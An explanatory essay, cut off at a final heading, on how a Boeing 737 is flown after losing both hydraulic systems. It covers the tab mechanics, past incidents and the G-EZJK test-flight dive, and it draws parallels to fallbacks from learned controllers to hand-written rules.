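# The Boeing 737's manual reversion as a model for falling back from learned controllers to simpler rules

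## Background: powered flight controls, learned controllers and fallbacks

The Boeing 737, a twin-engined airliner in production since the 1960s, normally uses two hydraulic systems, A and B, to move its main control surfaces. If both fail, the pilots can still move the ailerons and elevators through cables using their own strength, while small hinged tabs use the airflow to provide part of the force. Pilots call this manual reversion. It is an example of a fallback, a planned change to a simpler way of operating when the normal way fails.

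Designers of AI systems plan fallbacks too. Some machines now run under a learned controller, one whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, and a natural precaution is to keep a simpler, hand-written controller ready to take over. When a 737 loses both hydraulic systems, the crew loses the hydraulic power that helps move the controls. The same pilot makes the decisions before and after the failure, and no computer was carrying the pilot's commands to the elevators beforehand. The parallel with learned controllers is therefore looser than a common description suggests, which wrongly has the aircraft dropping from computer control to direct mechanical control.

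### The control surfaces and the force they need

The ailerons are panels at the back of each wing. When the pilot turns the control wheel right, the right aileron goes up and the left one goes down. The right wing loses lift and the left wing gains it, so the aircraft rolls right. The elevators sit at the back of the horizontal tail. Pulling the control column raises them, so the air pushes the tail down and the nose comes up. The rudder, on the upright fin, swings the nose left or right when the pilot presses the pedals.

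The front part of the horizontal tail, the stabiliser, also moves on a 737, but slowly. If the pilot has to keep pulling on the column to hold level flight, tilting the stabiliser a little removes the need to pull. This adjustment is called stabiliser trim.

Holding any of these surfaces out in a fast airstream takes effort. Engineers measure it as the hinge moment, the twisting effect of the air loads about the surface's hinge:

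H = C × ½ρV² × S × c

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the area of the surface and c its length from front to back. C is a number that depends on the surface's shape and how far it has moved. Doubling the speed multiplies the hinge moment by four. Doubling every dimension of the surface multiplies it by eight, because the area grows fourfold and the length doubles. The FAA's *Flight Controls*, a chapter in the American aviation regulator's handbook for pilots, loosely describes the forces as rising "exponentially" as aircraft grew larger and faster. They actually rise with the square of the speed and the cube of the surface's dimensions, which is still fast enough to exceed a pilot's strength.

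A designer can gear the column so that a light pull moves a heavy surface, but the column then has to travel further, and the space in front of the pilot is limited. Tabs were an early way around this problem. Flying's *Hinge Moments Explained* credits the German engineer Anton Flettner with tabs that for decades let pilots move the controls of large aircraft with their own strength.

In a cable-and-hydraulic aircraft, the pilot's cable opens a valve, and fluid under pressure drives a piston that moves the control surface. As the surface moves, a linkage closes the valve, so the surface stops at the position the pilot commanded. On the 737, the power control unit does this. Because the pilot no longer feels the air load, designers add artificial resistance to the column. The 737's elevator feel computer sets this resistance from airspeed and stabiliser position. Despite its name, it does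 not transmit the pilot's commands to the elevators.

Fly-by-wire replaces the physical connection between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces with an electrical one. On an airliner, computers normally calculate how far each surface should move, and hydraulic pistons may still move it. The way the command is transmitted is therefore separate from the source of the force, but the common description of the 737 conflates the two.

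| Aircraft | What carries the pilot's command | What supplies the force |
|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft | Cables and rods | The pilot |
| 737, normal flight | Cables | Hydraulic power control units |
| 737, manual reversion | Cables | The pilots, with help from air on the tabs |
| Fly-by-wire airliner | Electrical signals, usually through computers | Hydraulic or electric actuators |

Between the second row and the third, only the last column changes.

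### Where the 737 does use computers

In Boeing's *737 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2007), the column, wheel and pedals are "linked mechanically to hydraulic power control units". If hydraulic systems A and B both fail, pilots can still move the elevators with the same columns, but they need more force to overcome friction and air loads. The rudder has a standby hydraulic system but no manual mode. *Boeing 737-73V, G-EZJK* (2010), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch on an incident involving a 737-700, explains that moving the rudder by hand would take too much force.

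The 737 MAX, the newest family, keeps this arrangement. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021) repeats the phrase about mechanical linking word for word. Boeing's *737-7/8/9 Elevator Control System Description and Safety Analysis* (2015), part of the MAX's certification paperwork, calls the aircraft's control systems "essentially unchanged from previous 737 models".

Computers can move some of the 737's flight controls. The autopilot can move the elevators, the ailerons and the stabiliser trim, and Boeing describes two other functions that work while the pilot flies by hand. The Speed Trim System monitors airspeed, vertical speed, thrust lever position and stabiliser position. When the aircraft drifts from the speed for which the pilot trimmed it, the system moves the stabiliser to restore that speed. Mach trim works above 0.615 times the speed of sound. The flight control computers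 calculate a position for a small actuator, which shifts the control column's resting position.

The MAX added another stabiliser function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly in the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the installation of new flight control computer software. The 737's computers can move its stabiliser, but they do not relay the pilot's pull on the column.

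The MAX's spoilers come closest to fitting the common description. Spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise to reduce lift, and raising them on one side helps the ailerons roll the aircraft. On earlier 737s, a mechanical mixer and cables moved them, according to the reference site AviationHunt. On the MAX, sensors on the first officer's wheel send signals to a unit called the Spoiler Control Electronics. The unit combines these with signals from the speed brake lever and commands each panel, according to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*. This fly-by-wire system is exposed to electrical faults. The FAA ordered inspections of the spoiler wiring after badly installed wire bundles caused spoilers to move without being commanded. In the worst case, several panels stuck up on one wing could overpower the pilot's roll control.

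The captain's wheel on the same aircraft is still connected by cable to the ailerons' power control units. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, after a total hydraulic failure the pilots roll the aircraft by turning their wheels, which moves the ailerons mechanically. The spoilers need pressure from hydraulic system A or B, so they stop working even if their electronics still work.

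### Servo tabs and balance tabs

Popular accounts often use the term "servo tabs" loosely to describe how a 737 flies without hydraulics, which obscures what the pilot's controls move.

A 1955 Royal Air Force training manual gives the clearest definitions of servo tabs and geared balance tabs, in the chapter *Trimming and Balance Tabs*. With a servo tab, the pilot's column connects only to the tab, and the control surface floats on its hinge until air pressing on the tab swings it across. With a geared balance tab, the pilot moves the surface itself, and a linkage turns the tab in the opposite direction, so that the air on the tab pushes the surface the way it is already going.

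A little algebra shows how different the two are. Let δ be the angle of the surface and τ the angle of its tab. For small movements, the number C in the hinge moment formula is roughly

C = −aδ − bτ

where a and b are positive. The first term is the air trying to push the surface back to neutral. The second is the contribution of the tab.

With a servo tab, no cable holds the surface, so it settles where the two terms cancel, at δ = −(b/a)τ. The pilot sets τ with the small force needed to turn the tab, and the air moves the surface. With a balance tab, the linkage sets τ = −kδ, where k is the gearing, so C = −(a − kb)δ. The tab reduces the resistance, but whoever is moving the surface still has to overcome the rest. If kb is half of a, for example, the pilot pulls half as hard as he would without the tab.

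The servo tab gives more help, but the RAF chapter's main criticism is that a tab loses most of its effect once it has turned more than about 20 degrees. A slow aircraft needs large movements of its control surfaces, and therefore large tab angles, so the simple servo tab is weakest at low speed. On a parked aircraft, moving the column moves the tabs but not the elevator.

The Bristol Britannia, a British turboprop airliner of the 1950s, flew this way. Strang's *Aircraft flight controls*, a patent that Bristol filed in 1955, describes an elevator that moves independently of the pilot's stick. Each elevator has four tabs, three for the stick and one for trim. The air load on the tabs is too light to give the pilot a proper feel for the controls, so a spring makes the stick heavier.

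Servo tabs moved the Britannia's ailerons, which drooped on the ground because nothing held them in place. *Bristol Britannia free floating controls*, a pilots' forum thread begun by b377, includes a story about a military pilot flying home from Singapore as a passenger. He saw both ailerons hanging down during the take-off run and stood up to warn the crew, who abandoned the take-off and then had to change the main wheel tyres. The captain refused to carry him the next day. The story is only a forum recollection, but it is a memorable illustration of how ailerons with servo tabs hang freely.

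The tabs on a 737's elevators belong to the second type. Rods link each one to the elevator control system, and the AAIB describes them as acting as balance tabs, "critical for manual control" after a double hydraulic failure. A 737 pilot in manual reversion therefore moves the elevator itself, and the forces are heavy because the tab cancels only part of the load.

### Learned controllers and hand-written rules

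Outside aviation, a plant that chills water to cool a large building can follow a fixed, hand-written rule. The plant starts its second chiller when the water coming back from the building is warmer than 14 °C and stops it when that water falls below 11 °C. An engineer picked those two numbers and can give reasons for them. Anyone can read the rule and work out what the plant will do at 13 °C.

Another way is to train a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The network receives the temperatures, the weather and the hour, and its outputs set the pumps and chillers. A training program uses several years of the plant's records to adjust the numbers until the settings use as little electricity as possible. The network may well run the plant for less money than the schedule does. But nobody chose its numbers one at a time, and engineers can't tell from reading them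 what the network will do on a day hotter than any in the records.

A learned controller differs from a hand-written rule in where its behaviour comes from. Either can be simple or complex, safe or unsafe. The 737 has many hand-written rules. On the MAX, the spoilers begin to rise when the control wheel has turned about 10 degrees. The Speed Trim System waits until ten seconds after take-off, and for five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switches. MCAS was also a hand-written rule, and a bad one. A person can inspect such a rule before it flies, which is an advantage, but somebody still has to notice what is wrong with it.

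A learned component can also be part of the remedy for a failure elsewhere in the aircraft, rather than the part that a simpler system backs up. The FAA handbook briefly describes, in a passage now dated, a NASA project to build a flight control system around a neural network that adapts in flight. One aim of the project was to help a pilot land an aircraft with a damaged airframe or a failed control surface.

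If the network in the cooling plant goes wrong, the pumps and chillers still have full power, but the plant has to fall back on a fixed schedule that controls them more crudely. In a 737, this would be like replacing the pilot in mid-flight while the hydraulics still worked.

To use the 737 as a model, we need to know which properties make its backup work and which of those an AI system can have, because having a simple layer under a sophisticated one is not enough. One useful property is that the cables are in use on every flight, so the column is already connected to the elevators when something fails. Another is that the tabs use the airflow to help move the elevators, and the airflow does not depend on hydraulic pressure. The pilot also keeps control throughout, so the same judgement is available after a failure.

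That last property is the hard one to copy. A system that passes control from a learned controller to a simpler backup needs a monitor to trigger the switch, as in the Simplex architecture from control engineering. The backup then has to handle whatever situation it inherits. Someone also has to be able to write the backup. For a cooling plant, an engineer can write an adequate one in two lines, because the job is mostly keeping the water cold. An AI system that writes software or handles a company's correspondence does work that nobody has managed to reduce to fixed rules, so it is much less clear what it would fall back to.

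## How the 737 is flown without hydraulic power

Pilots fly a 737 by muscle power only after two of its hydraulic systems, A and B, have failed. Each has a fluid reservoir, a pump on one of the engines and an electric pump. Either system can power all the flight controls with no loss of controllability, according to Boeing's *737-6Q8/-7Q8/-8Q8 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2002). If system A leaks around its engine pump, a standpipe in the reservoir keeps about a fifth of the fluid for the electric pump. A leak in the parts that both pumps share drains the system completely. As the pressure falls, amber lights marked LOW PRESSURE come on above the pilots.

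### From the column to the elevators

A pilot raises the nose by pulling the column. Cables carry the movement to the tail, where it opens valves in the elevators' power control units. Fluid at about 3,000 pounds per square inch then pushes the pistons that raise the elevators. A tube joins the left elevator to the right, so the two move together.

With hydraulic power on, the pilot supplies almost none of the force that moves the control surfaces. The clearest figures are for the rudder's main power control unit, which can push with about 5,900 pounds of force, according to the *Aircraft Accident Report* on USAir Flight 427, a 737-300 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. The report is by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents. Boeing's submission to the same investigation, published by the FAA (2022), gives the normal force at the unit's input as half a pound, so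 the unit can multiply that force nearly 12,000 times.

Without hydraulic pressure, the pilot's pull still moves the cables and opens the valve, but the piston doesn't move. The column keeps coming back until a small crank on the power control unit meets a metal stop. The crank can't move any further relative to the unit, so the rest of the pull passes through the unit to the elevator.

The NTSB report describes such a stop on the rudder's unit. Even with the hydraulics working, the crank hits this stop if a pilot pushes a pedal faster than the unit can respond, and the force from the pedal then goes through to the rudder. The rudder officially has no manual mode, but the NTSB notes that a pilot who pushes hard enough can move it somewhat without hydraulic power.

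The stop would be useless if the piston could not move. Hydraulic fluid barely compresses, so fluid trapped on both sides of the piston would hold it in place. The rudder's main unit therefore has a bypass valve for each hydraulic system. The valve stays closed under pressure and opens when the pressure is lost, letting fluid flow from one side of the piston to the other. In its submission, Boeing describes this flow as "essentially unrestricted" and explains that the valve lets the rudder keep its full speed of movement after one system fails.

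Boeing was describing the rudder there, but the elevator and aileron units need some equivalent, because pilots could not move those surfaces by hand against a locked piston. Fairey Hydraulics' *A.P.105D—1305—1* (1978), a manual for an aileron actuator on another aircraft, already describes an automatic change to manual control after a hydraulic failure. Pressure holds a bypass valve on its seat, and the valve comes off when the pressure fails.

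### From the wheel to the ailerons

Cables from the control wheel run to power control units in the wheel well, in the middle of the aircraft, and an extra set of cables runs from there through each wing to the ailerons. When hydraulic pressure is available, the units pull the wing cables, and the spoilers help roll the aircraft.

Without hydraulic pressure, the spoilers stay flat and the pilot moves the ailerons by hand through both sets of cables. Tabs on the ailerons take some of the load. The most specific account of what happens at the power control units comes from a poor source, Wordwall's *ata 27*, an unsigned training quiz that does not name its aircraft. In one of its answer options, stops inside the units make their housings move, and the housings drive the wing cables. This is consistent with the stop on the 737's rudder unit.

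### Why no monitor is needed

Neither sequence depends on detecting the failure. The loss of pressure itself opens the bypass valve, and the metal stops are in place on every flight. The pilot's pull reaches the elevators even if nobody has noticed the amber lights. The manual path therefore needs no equivalent of the monitor in a Simplex architecture.

The rudder's backup is the standby hydraulic system, which has no pressure in normal flight. On the 737-300, the standby pump starts automatically if system A or B loses pressure during take-off or landing, but only above 60 knots, or in the air with the flaps out. At other times, a pilot has to turn on the pump by moving a switch to STBY RUD.

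The manual path takes over without anyone deciding to switch only because the failure is a loss of pressure. If a valve jams open while the pressure is still on, the piston pushes the surface the wrong way and the pilot has to push against it. According to the NTSB, when the rudder valve is jammed, each further inch of pedal travel after the crank meets its stop takes about 300 pounds of extra force.

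The pilots can still switch to manual reversion in such a case by turning off the hydraulics. Two overhead switches, one for each system, close the valves that feed the ailerons, elevators and rudder. But the pilots first have to work out that a power control unit is the cause and that switching it off will help. A learned controller that goes wrong is usually more like the jammed valve. It still has full control of the machine but its output is bad, so a person or a monitor has to detect the fault.

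### How the tab lightens the elevator

The background section used a shortened formula for the number C in the hinge moment, which engineers call the hinge-moment coefficient. The fuller version is

C_h = b0 + b1·α + b2·δe + b3·δt

δe is the angle of the elevator and δt is the angle of its tab relative to the elevator, both positive when the trailing edge is down. α is the angle at which the air meets the tail. The constant b0 accounts for any twist when all three angles are zero, for instance because the tail's cross-section is not symmetrical. The other constants give the change in C_h per degree of α, δe and δt. On an ordinary elevator, b2 and b3 are both negative, so the air pushes a lowered elevator back up, and a lowered tab also pushes the elevator up.

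Take some illustrative numbers, which are not Boeing's: b2 = −0.012 and b3 = −0.006 per degree. Leave out b0 and α for the moment. A pilot who wants 5 degrees of up elevator, so that δe = −5, has to hold it against

C_h = (−0.012)(−5) = 0.060

if the tab stays in line with the elevator. Now add a linkage that moves the tab one degree in the opposite direction for each degree of elevator. The tab goes 5 degrees down, and

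C_h = (−0.012)(−5) + (−0.006)(5) = 0.030

The tab halves the load the pilot has to overcome. Gearing it to move 1.5 degrees for each degree of elevator would reduce the figure to 0.015, and at 2 degrees it would reach zero. Beyond that, the tab would push the elevator further in whichever direction it had started to move, so a designer has to leave some of the load for the pilot to feel.

Speed affects the pilot's effort as much as gearing does. The moment resisting each degree of elevator movement varies with the square of the speed, so slowing from 250 knots to 150 cuts it to 36 percent. A slower aircraft needs larger elevator movements, however, so the pilot's effort falls by less than the moment does.

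The same formula shows what happens if a mechanic sets the tab slightly wrong. Call the error ε, so that δt = −δe + ε. A free elevator, with nobody holding the column, moves until C_h is zero. With the illustrative numbers, that happens at

δe = (b0 + b1·α)/0.006 − ε

At a given angle of attack, a tab that sits one degree too far up makes the elevator settle one degree further down, which pushes the nose down. If the tab were fixed to the elevator with no linkage, the same error would move the elevator only half a degree. The gearing halves the pilot's effort but doubles the effect of a rigging error, and a tab geared to cancel nearly all of the load would be extremely sensitive to such errors.

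With hydraulic pressure on, the pistons easily hold the elevators where the pilot puts them, however the tabs are set, so a badly set tab goes unnoticed. It is a latent fault, one that stays hidden until the faulty part is needed. On the 737 in the AAIB report, the elevator settled at 7 to 8 degrees down without hydraulic pressure, when level flight needed 5.

If the elevator settles by itself at the wrong angle for level flight, the pilot can pull against it or trim the stabiliser until level flight requires that angle.

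### What the pilots keep and what they lose

Stabiliser trim still works because an electric motor moves the stabiliser, and the pilots can also move it by hand. The table shows how losing hydraulic power affects the other main systems.

| Part of the aircraft | After systems A and B have both failed |
|---|---|
| Elevators and ailerons | The pilots move them by hand |
| Rudder | Works on the standby hydraulic system |
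| Stabiliser trim | Works |
| Spoilers | Do not work |
| Autopilots | Do not work |
| Flaps at the back of the wing | An electric motor moves them |
| Flaps and slats at the front of the wing | The standby system extends them |
| Landing gear | The pilots release it by hand and can't raise it again |
| Wheel brakes | Work on a limited store of pressure |
| Nose wheel steering | Does not work |
| Thrust reversers | Work slowly on the standby system |

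The autopilots move the elevators and ailerons through the hydraulic systems, so a double hydraulic failure disables them even if their computers still work. The crew then has to fly the whole approach by hand when hand-flying is hardest, because the pilots have also lost the hydraulic power that helps them move the controls.

Some 737s retain a little automation in manual reversion. *MANUAL REVERSION or LOSS OF SYSTEM A AND SYSTEM B*, a set of study notes posted online, describes a function that moves the rudder slightly when the captain turns the wheel, to help the aircraft into a turn. It works through the standby rudder unit and does not move the pedals. On aircraft without this function, small rudder inputs may help with turns, but the notes advise against them. The rudder still has hydraulic power while the ailerons do not, so a pilot can easily apply too much rudder.

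### Heavy controls, a dead band and shallow turns

The controls are heavier without hydraulic power. According to Boeing figures in the NTSB report, a pilot needs about 40 pounds of force at the wheel to start a roll and about 60 pounds at the column to start a change in pitch. A large correction can take more.

An American certification rule gives a sense of how heavy that is. In the flight tests it covers, the controls may require no more than 75 pounds of force in pitch and 50 in roll for a short effort with both hands, 50 and 25 for a short effort with one hand, and 10 and 5 for a sustained effort. A contributor copied the rule into ATR Newby's *B737* (2004), a thread on a pilots' forum.

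The control forces in manual reversion are within the two-handed limits but exceed the one-handed ones. A pilot normally flies an approach with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers, so in manual reversion someone else has to handle the thrust. The limits on sustained force explain why the pilots in the thread keep bringing up trim. Nobody can hold 60 pounds for a whole approach, but good trim makes that unnecessary. One of them, the second pilot on a test flight in an older 737-200, found a level turn almost impossible unless his colleague trimmed during it.

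Pilots disagree about how hard it is to fly the 737 without hydraulic power. One contributor to the thread said the 737-200 was about as physically demanding as he could handle and thought there was a significant chance that the aircraft would not survive the landing. In another thread, *737 question*, a pilot who had done about 50 test flights with manual reversion in a year found the 737-300 very heavy but far from impossible to fly. Practice probably explains much of the difference, and the aircraft model may too.

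A third pilot compared the feel to pushing against a hydraulic damper, where pushing harder doesn't speed up the movement. One would expect this if the pilot is forcing fluid through a bypass valve. He advised starting each movement early and waiting. The ailerons also do not spring back when the pilot relaxes, so returning the wheel to neutral takes a second effort.

In pitch, the control column has a dead band, a range of movement around neutral that doesn't move the elevators. Lost motion probably causes much of it, since the column has to take up the valve's travel before the crank reaches its stop. The pilot works around the dead band by trimming slightly nose-up and holding light forward pressure on the column. This keeps the linkage against one side of the gap, so a small change in pressure moves the elevators at once.

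The best-known advice is to bank no more than 20 degrees. It comes from a passage of the airline's flight manual that a contributor typed into ATR Newby's thread. The study notes give the same limit, which is some confirmation, though weaker than the manual itself would be. According to the notes, the limit is there because the spoilers are lost, which leaves the aircraft slow to roll back out of a steep turn. A shallow turn also needs less elevator, because the pilot has to pull back to get the extra lift a turn requires, which is about 6 percent more than in level flight at 20 degrees of bank and about 15 percent more at 30 degrees.

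The rest of the passage is about avoiding sudden demands. It tells the crew to fly wide patterns with a long straight approach, to configure and trim the aircraft for landing early, and to expect much less ability to handle a crosswind. Thrust changes have to be small or slow, because the engines hang below the wing and a burst of power pushes the nose up faster than the pilot can push it down. After landing, the crew brakes steadily and stops on the runway without taxiing.

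### What the manual path shares with the normal one

The manual path is simple mainly because Boeing added so little to make it. It uses the same columns, wheels, cables, elevators and ailerons as the powered path, and the same power control units without hydraulic pressure. It does not need the pumps, reservoirs, pipes or fluid of systems A and B, but it depends on almost everything else the powered path uses.

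A broken cable, a jammed elevator or an unconscious crew would therefore disable both the normal path and the manual one. Boeing provided separate protection against jams. If one control column sticks, the pilots can pull hard enough to disconnect it from the other, and the column that still moves can control the elevators well enough to land. Boeing warns that the forces needed are higher than in manual reversion. A contributor to ATR Newby's thread put the extra force at 31 pounds to disconnect the columns and 100 pounds to get 4 degrees of elevator.

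If the ailerons jam, a similar mechanism lets the first officer's wheel move the spoilers alone, but the spoilers need hydraulic system A or B. The 737 can cope with jammed ailerons or a total hydraulic failure, but a crew facing both could turn the aircraft only with the rudder and engines.

The rudder's backup also shares parts with the main system. On the 737-300, the main and standby units take their commands from the same run of cable and move the same single rudder panel. The NTSB compared large airliners with two engines on the wings and found no other with a single panel and a single main actuator. The others had a split rudder, several actuators or some mechanical way of moving the rudder. The NTSB blamed uncommanded rudder movements for the Pittsburgh crash and for another in 1991. After the Pittsburgh crash, it recommended a failure analysis of the rudder system, and in May 1999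 the FAA formed a board to carry it out, according to the FAA's *737 Flight Controls Engineering Test and Evaluation Board* (2022). Lopez and Norris reported in FlightGlobal that the NTSB wanted a "reliably redundant" rudder.

Manual reversion relies on the same pilot as powered flight. This is a weakness if the crew is incapacitated, but an advantage in a hydraulic failure, because the pilot already knows the aircraft's height and where the runway is. An engineer who adds a backup to a learned controller, however, often wants the backup to share as little as possible with the main controller, because the main controller's decisions are what failed.

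### The 747's four hydraulic systems

Boeing was designing the 747 at about the time the 737 first flew, but gave the 747 no manual reversion, and the obvious reason is its size. The first 747s had a wingspan of almost 60 metres, slightly more than twice that of the first 737s, which makes the hinge moments roughly eight times as large at the same speed. The 737's 60 pounds of force at the column would become about 480. Larger tabs or different gearing could reduce that, but hardly enough for a pilot to manage a whole approach.

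The 747 has four hydraulic systems, one for each engine, instead of a manual backup. Boeing spread them across the control surfaces so that a crew that loses one system keeps most of its control. The Douglas DC-9, a jet about the size of the 737, never needed hydraulics for its primary controls, as one of the forum pilots pointed out. He guessed that Boeing had not done the same because it was planning much larger versions of the 737. If so, using hydraulics was the right choice, since the later models are far heavier than the original.

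The 747's approach handles failures that strike one system at a time well, but all four systems rely on fluid in pipes, and some of those pipes run to the same place. On 12 August 1985, a pressure bulkhead at the back of a Japan Air Lines 747 burst after a faulty repair. The escaping air destroyed most of the fin and broke the lines of all four systems. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event that disables both the main system and its backups. The crew kept the aircraft flying for about half an hour, largely by varying the thrust of the engines, before it hit a mountain and 520 of the 524 people on board died.

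Losing hydraulic fluid would not have disabled hand-operated elevators, though they might not have saved an aircraft that had lost most of its fin. Boeing responded by adding a device that shuts off the line to the tail in one of the four hydraulic systems if fluid starts pouring out of it, but never gave the 747 a manual mode.

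## What happened when 737s flew on the manual path

At least three American airline crews have lost hydraulic systems A and B with passengers on board, in 1985, 1992 and 2006, and all three landed their 737s safely. Pilots also fly the manual path to check it after maintenance. On six such flights in Britain the aircraft pitched up or down uncontrollably, and one aircraft was nearly lost although its hydraulics had no fault.

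### Alaska Airlines Flight 250

Flight 250, a 737-700, left Los Angeles for Mexico City around midnight on the night of 18 October 2006. System B failed in cruise just after the aircraft entered Mexican airspace, and the crew turned back. System A still worked, so the pilots had normal control. On final approach they extended the flaps and lowered the landing gear. About five minutes later, when the aircraft was some 800 feet above the ground, system A's fluid gauge fell to zero and the system's two LOW PRESSURE lights came on. The pilots found the aircraft difficult to control in manual reversion but landed it at 3:30 in the morning with no injuries, according to *Aviation Accident Summary LAX07IA014*, a reprint of the NTSB's text.

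The crew probably did not fly by hand for long. An airliner on a normal approach descends at 700 or 800 feet a minute, so landing from that height takes about a minute. The crew noticed that the pressure gauge still read 2,900 pounds per square inch for about a minute after the fluid gauge had reached zero. The ailerons and elevators may therefore have had hydraulic power for part of that last minute, although the NTSB's account is vague about the order of events. The landing is good evidence that a crew can cope when the second system fails close to the ground, but much weaker evidence about flying a 737 this way for an hour.

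The NTSB's account is inconsistent about which system failed first. In the narrative, system B failed first. Maintenance staff found that the pump on the number 2 engine had failed and that a nut joining two of system B's tubes had come unscrewed. Boeing's investigators attributed the loss of system B to the nut, while the NTSB attributed it to the pump in its summary. System A then failed because a titanium tube leading to a spoiler broke. In the statement of probable cause, however, the pump belongs to system A and the broken tube to system B. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 370277* contains the same reversal, so the error is very probably the NTSB's own. The narrative is more reliable because the crew's warnings, the maintenance findings and Boeing's account all agree with it.

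The order matters because the crew flew home on a system with a tube close to breaking, though every gauge showed normal readings. A fatigue crack had started at a weld and spread about halfway around the tube. Boeing already knew that this tube could fail and had changed to stainless steel on newer aircraft, but Alaska Airlines had not yet replaced the old tube on this one.

### AirCal in 1985 and Continental in 1992

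On 27 June 1985, an AirCal 737-200 was cruising from San Francisco to Los Angeles when a warning light showed low fluid in system B. The captain worked through the failure check and switched B to the setting that sends pressure only to the rudder. As he did so, system A failed. The crew then found that another malfunction kept them from lowering the flaps at the back of the wing. They landed without incident, and all 96 people on board were unhurt, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

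Conditions were favorable, with daylight and a nine-knot wind almost straight down the runway, so the crew had no real crosswind to handle. The NTSB's findings include a fatigued pump and a separated seal, but also a shutoff valve that someone had switched off and an inattentive captain. This suggests that the crew's switching contributed to the loss of pressure, though the NTSB did not explain how.

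The Continental failure is more instructive. On 15 July 1992, a 737-200 with 88 people on board lost both hydraulic systems on final approach to Oklahoma City. The captain broke off the approach and landed at a nearby military airport with longer runways. Breaking off was a bold choice if the hydraulic pressure had already gone, because climbing away takes a sudden increase in thrust, which crews in manual reversion should avoid.

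Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 363298* (2024) reproduces the NTSB's explanation. In the left wheel well, one of system A's return lines, which carry used fluid back to the reservoir, had rubbed against a bracket until a hole wore through. The crew should have lost only system A, but a mechanic had earlier cross-connected a return line from system A with one from system B, so fluid from B flowed into A and out through the same hole.

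The aircraft had two nominally independent hydraulic systems, but a wrong connection let a single hole drain both, turning an ordinary leak into a common-cause failure. The fault was latent, with all gauges and tests normal until the hole opened. The maintenance records did not show when the mistake was made.

Three safe landings out of three are encouraging, but three is a small number. Suppose that each crew in manual reversion has the same probability p of losing the aircraft. The chance of three safe landings in a row is then

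(1 − p)³

If the backup failed half the time, there would still be a 12.5 percent chance that all three crews landed, so they could have been lucky. That chance drops below 5 percent only if the failure rate is more than about 63 percent. The landings are therefore good evidence against a backup that nearly always fails, but three are too few to tell whether it fails one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

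### How G-EZJK's tab came to be wrong

None of these crews knew beforehand how well their elevator tabs were set. Britain's AAIB investigated a case in which a 737-700, G-EZJK, had a badly set tab.

The airline was returning the aircraft to its owner at the end of a lease. On 1 December 2008, a captain flew it to Southend for maintenance and tested manual reversion on the way. In this test, the pilots switch off the hydraulic supply to the flight controls and turn the trim wheel by hand until the aircraft flies level, counting the turns. The captain needed 11.5 turns in the nose-up direction, within the limit of 12 in Boeing's maintenance manual.

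Because the result was within limits, the captain followed the airline's policy and left it out of the aircraft's technical log. He wrote the number and "NU", for nose up, in the margin of his test schedule and gave a copy to a contractor who represented the airline. The contractor considered it another company's problem and left the copy on his desk.

A second contractor, working for that other company, heard the result in conversation and did not write it down. About ten days later he remembered it and filled in a work request asking for an adjustment because the trim needed "11 turns nose down". His colleague, who had the correct figure on his desk, was away. Three departments of the maintenance company signed the form without a technical review, and a planner copied its wording onto a work card.

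The tab needed to move 0.05 inches down at the trailing edge, but the mechanics, working from the card, calculated that it should move 0.105 inches up. Half a turn of the rod that positions the tab moves it 0.1 inches, so they made that adjustment and avoided adjusting a finer fitting. This left the tab 0.15 inches, or just under 4 millimetres, from its correct position. The AAIB equated this error to about 18 nose-down turns of the trim wheel.

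The engineers carried out the duplicate inspection that maintenance rules required and found nothing wrong. Boeing's manual gave inspectors no way to recognise a badly set tab, so they could do little more than confirm that the mechanics had followed the card. An engineer who checks a backup controller against a mistaken specification will pass it for the same reason.

Other chances to catch the error were missed. The manual's flight-test procedure includes troubleshooting steps to complete before adjusting the rods, but the mechanics skipped them and used only the adjustment procedure. The company's staff also thought the request was unusual, because it did not come from the technical log and had no pilot's report attached. They did the work anyway, since the customer had signed for it.

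### The dive of 12 January 2009

The same captain returned to fly the check that the manual requires after a tab adjustment. His co-pilot had flown only one post-maintenance check before, on a different type of aircraft, and the captain briefed him in a taxi on the way to Southend. Two observers flew with them on behalf of the owner and the next airline, and one of them sat on a storage cupboard without a harness.

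At 15,000 feet and about 250 knots, the pilots switched off the two hydraulic supplies, A and B, one at a time. The controls worked normally on either system alone. Then, with A off, the co-pilot switched off B.

| Seconds after both systems were off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The elevators moved from 5 degrees down to just over 8, and the nose began to drop |
| 5 | The captain had the control column fully back |
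| 10 | The aircraft had lost almost 300 feet, and the captain began rolling it to the left |
| 17 | He told the co-pilot to get ready to restore the hydraulics |
| 33 | He made an urgency call to air traffic control as the overspeed warning sounded |
| 100 | The pilots switched the hydraulics back on |

The captain was pulling with more than 170 pounds of force, over twice what the American certification rule allows for a short effort with both hands. This briefly returned the elevators to where they had been before the switch-off, but he couldn't hold them there.

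Restoring hydraulic power would have solved the problem at once. The captain wanted to, but he had learned in training to roll the aircraft and let go of the controls first. He believed the returning power could otherwise overstress the airframe or injure him, so he banked 70 degrees to the left and released the column.

The co-pilot did not understand what the captain wanted. He answered "say again", the captain replied "and back", and the switches stayed off. The captain thought the hydraulics were back on and blamed the heavy controls on the aircraft's speed. For more than a minute, nobody in the cockpit discussed what was happening. The co-pilot realised something was seriously wrong only when he heard the captain make the urgency call.

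By then the bank had reached 91 degrees. The nose dropped to 30 degrees below the horizon and the rate of descent peaked at 20,000 feet a minute. The captain reduced thrust and pulled the speed brake lever, which did nothing because the pilots had switched off the spoilers for the test. The aircraft reached 429 knots, and its lowest recorded altitude was 5,655 feet. The captain did not ask whether the switches were on until he had levelled off at about 7,000 feet. The pilots landed at Southend, where an inspection found no structural damage.

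The AAIB concluded that the captain's pull would not have stopped the descent by itself. At the higher speed, the same force moved the column less than half as far as before. But a 737 needs more down elevator to keep its nose level as it speeds up, so the roughly 6 degrees of down elevator the captain was holding was no longer enough to keep the nose from rising. The recovery depended partly on this tendency, and on having thousands of feet to spare.

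### The help that the test had switched off

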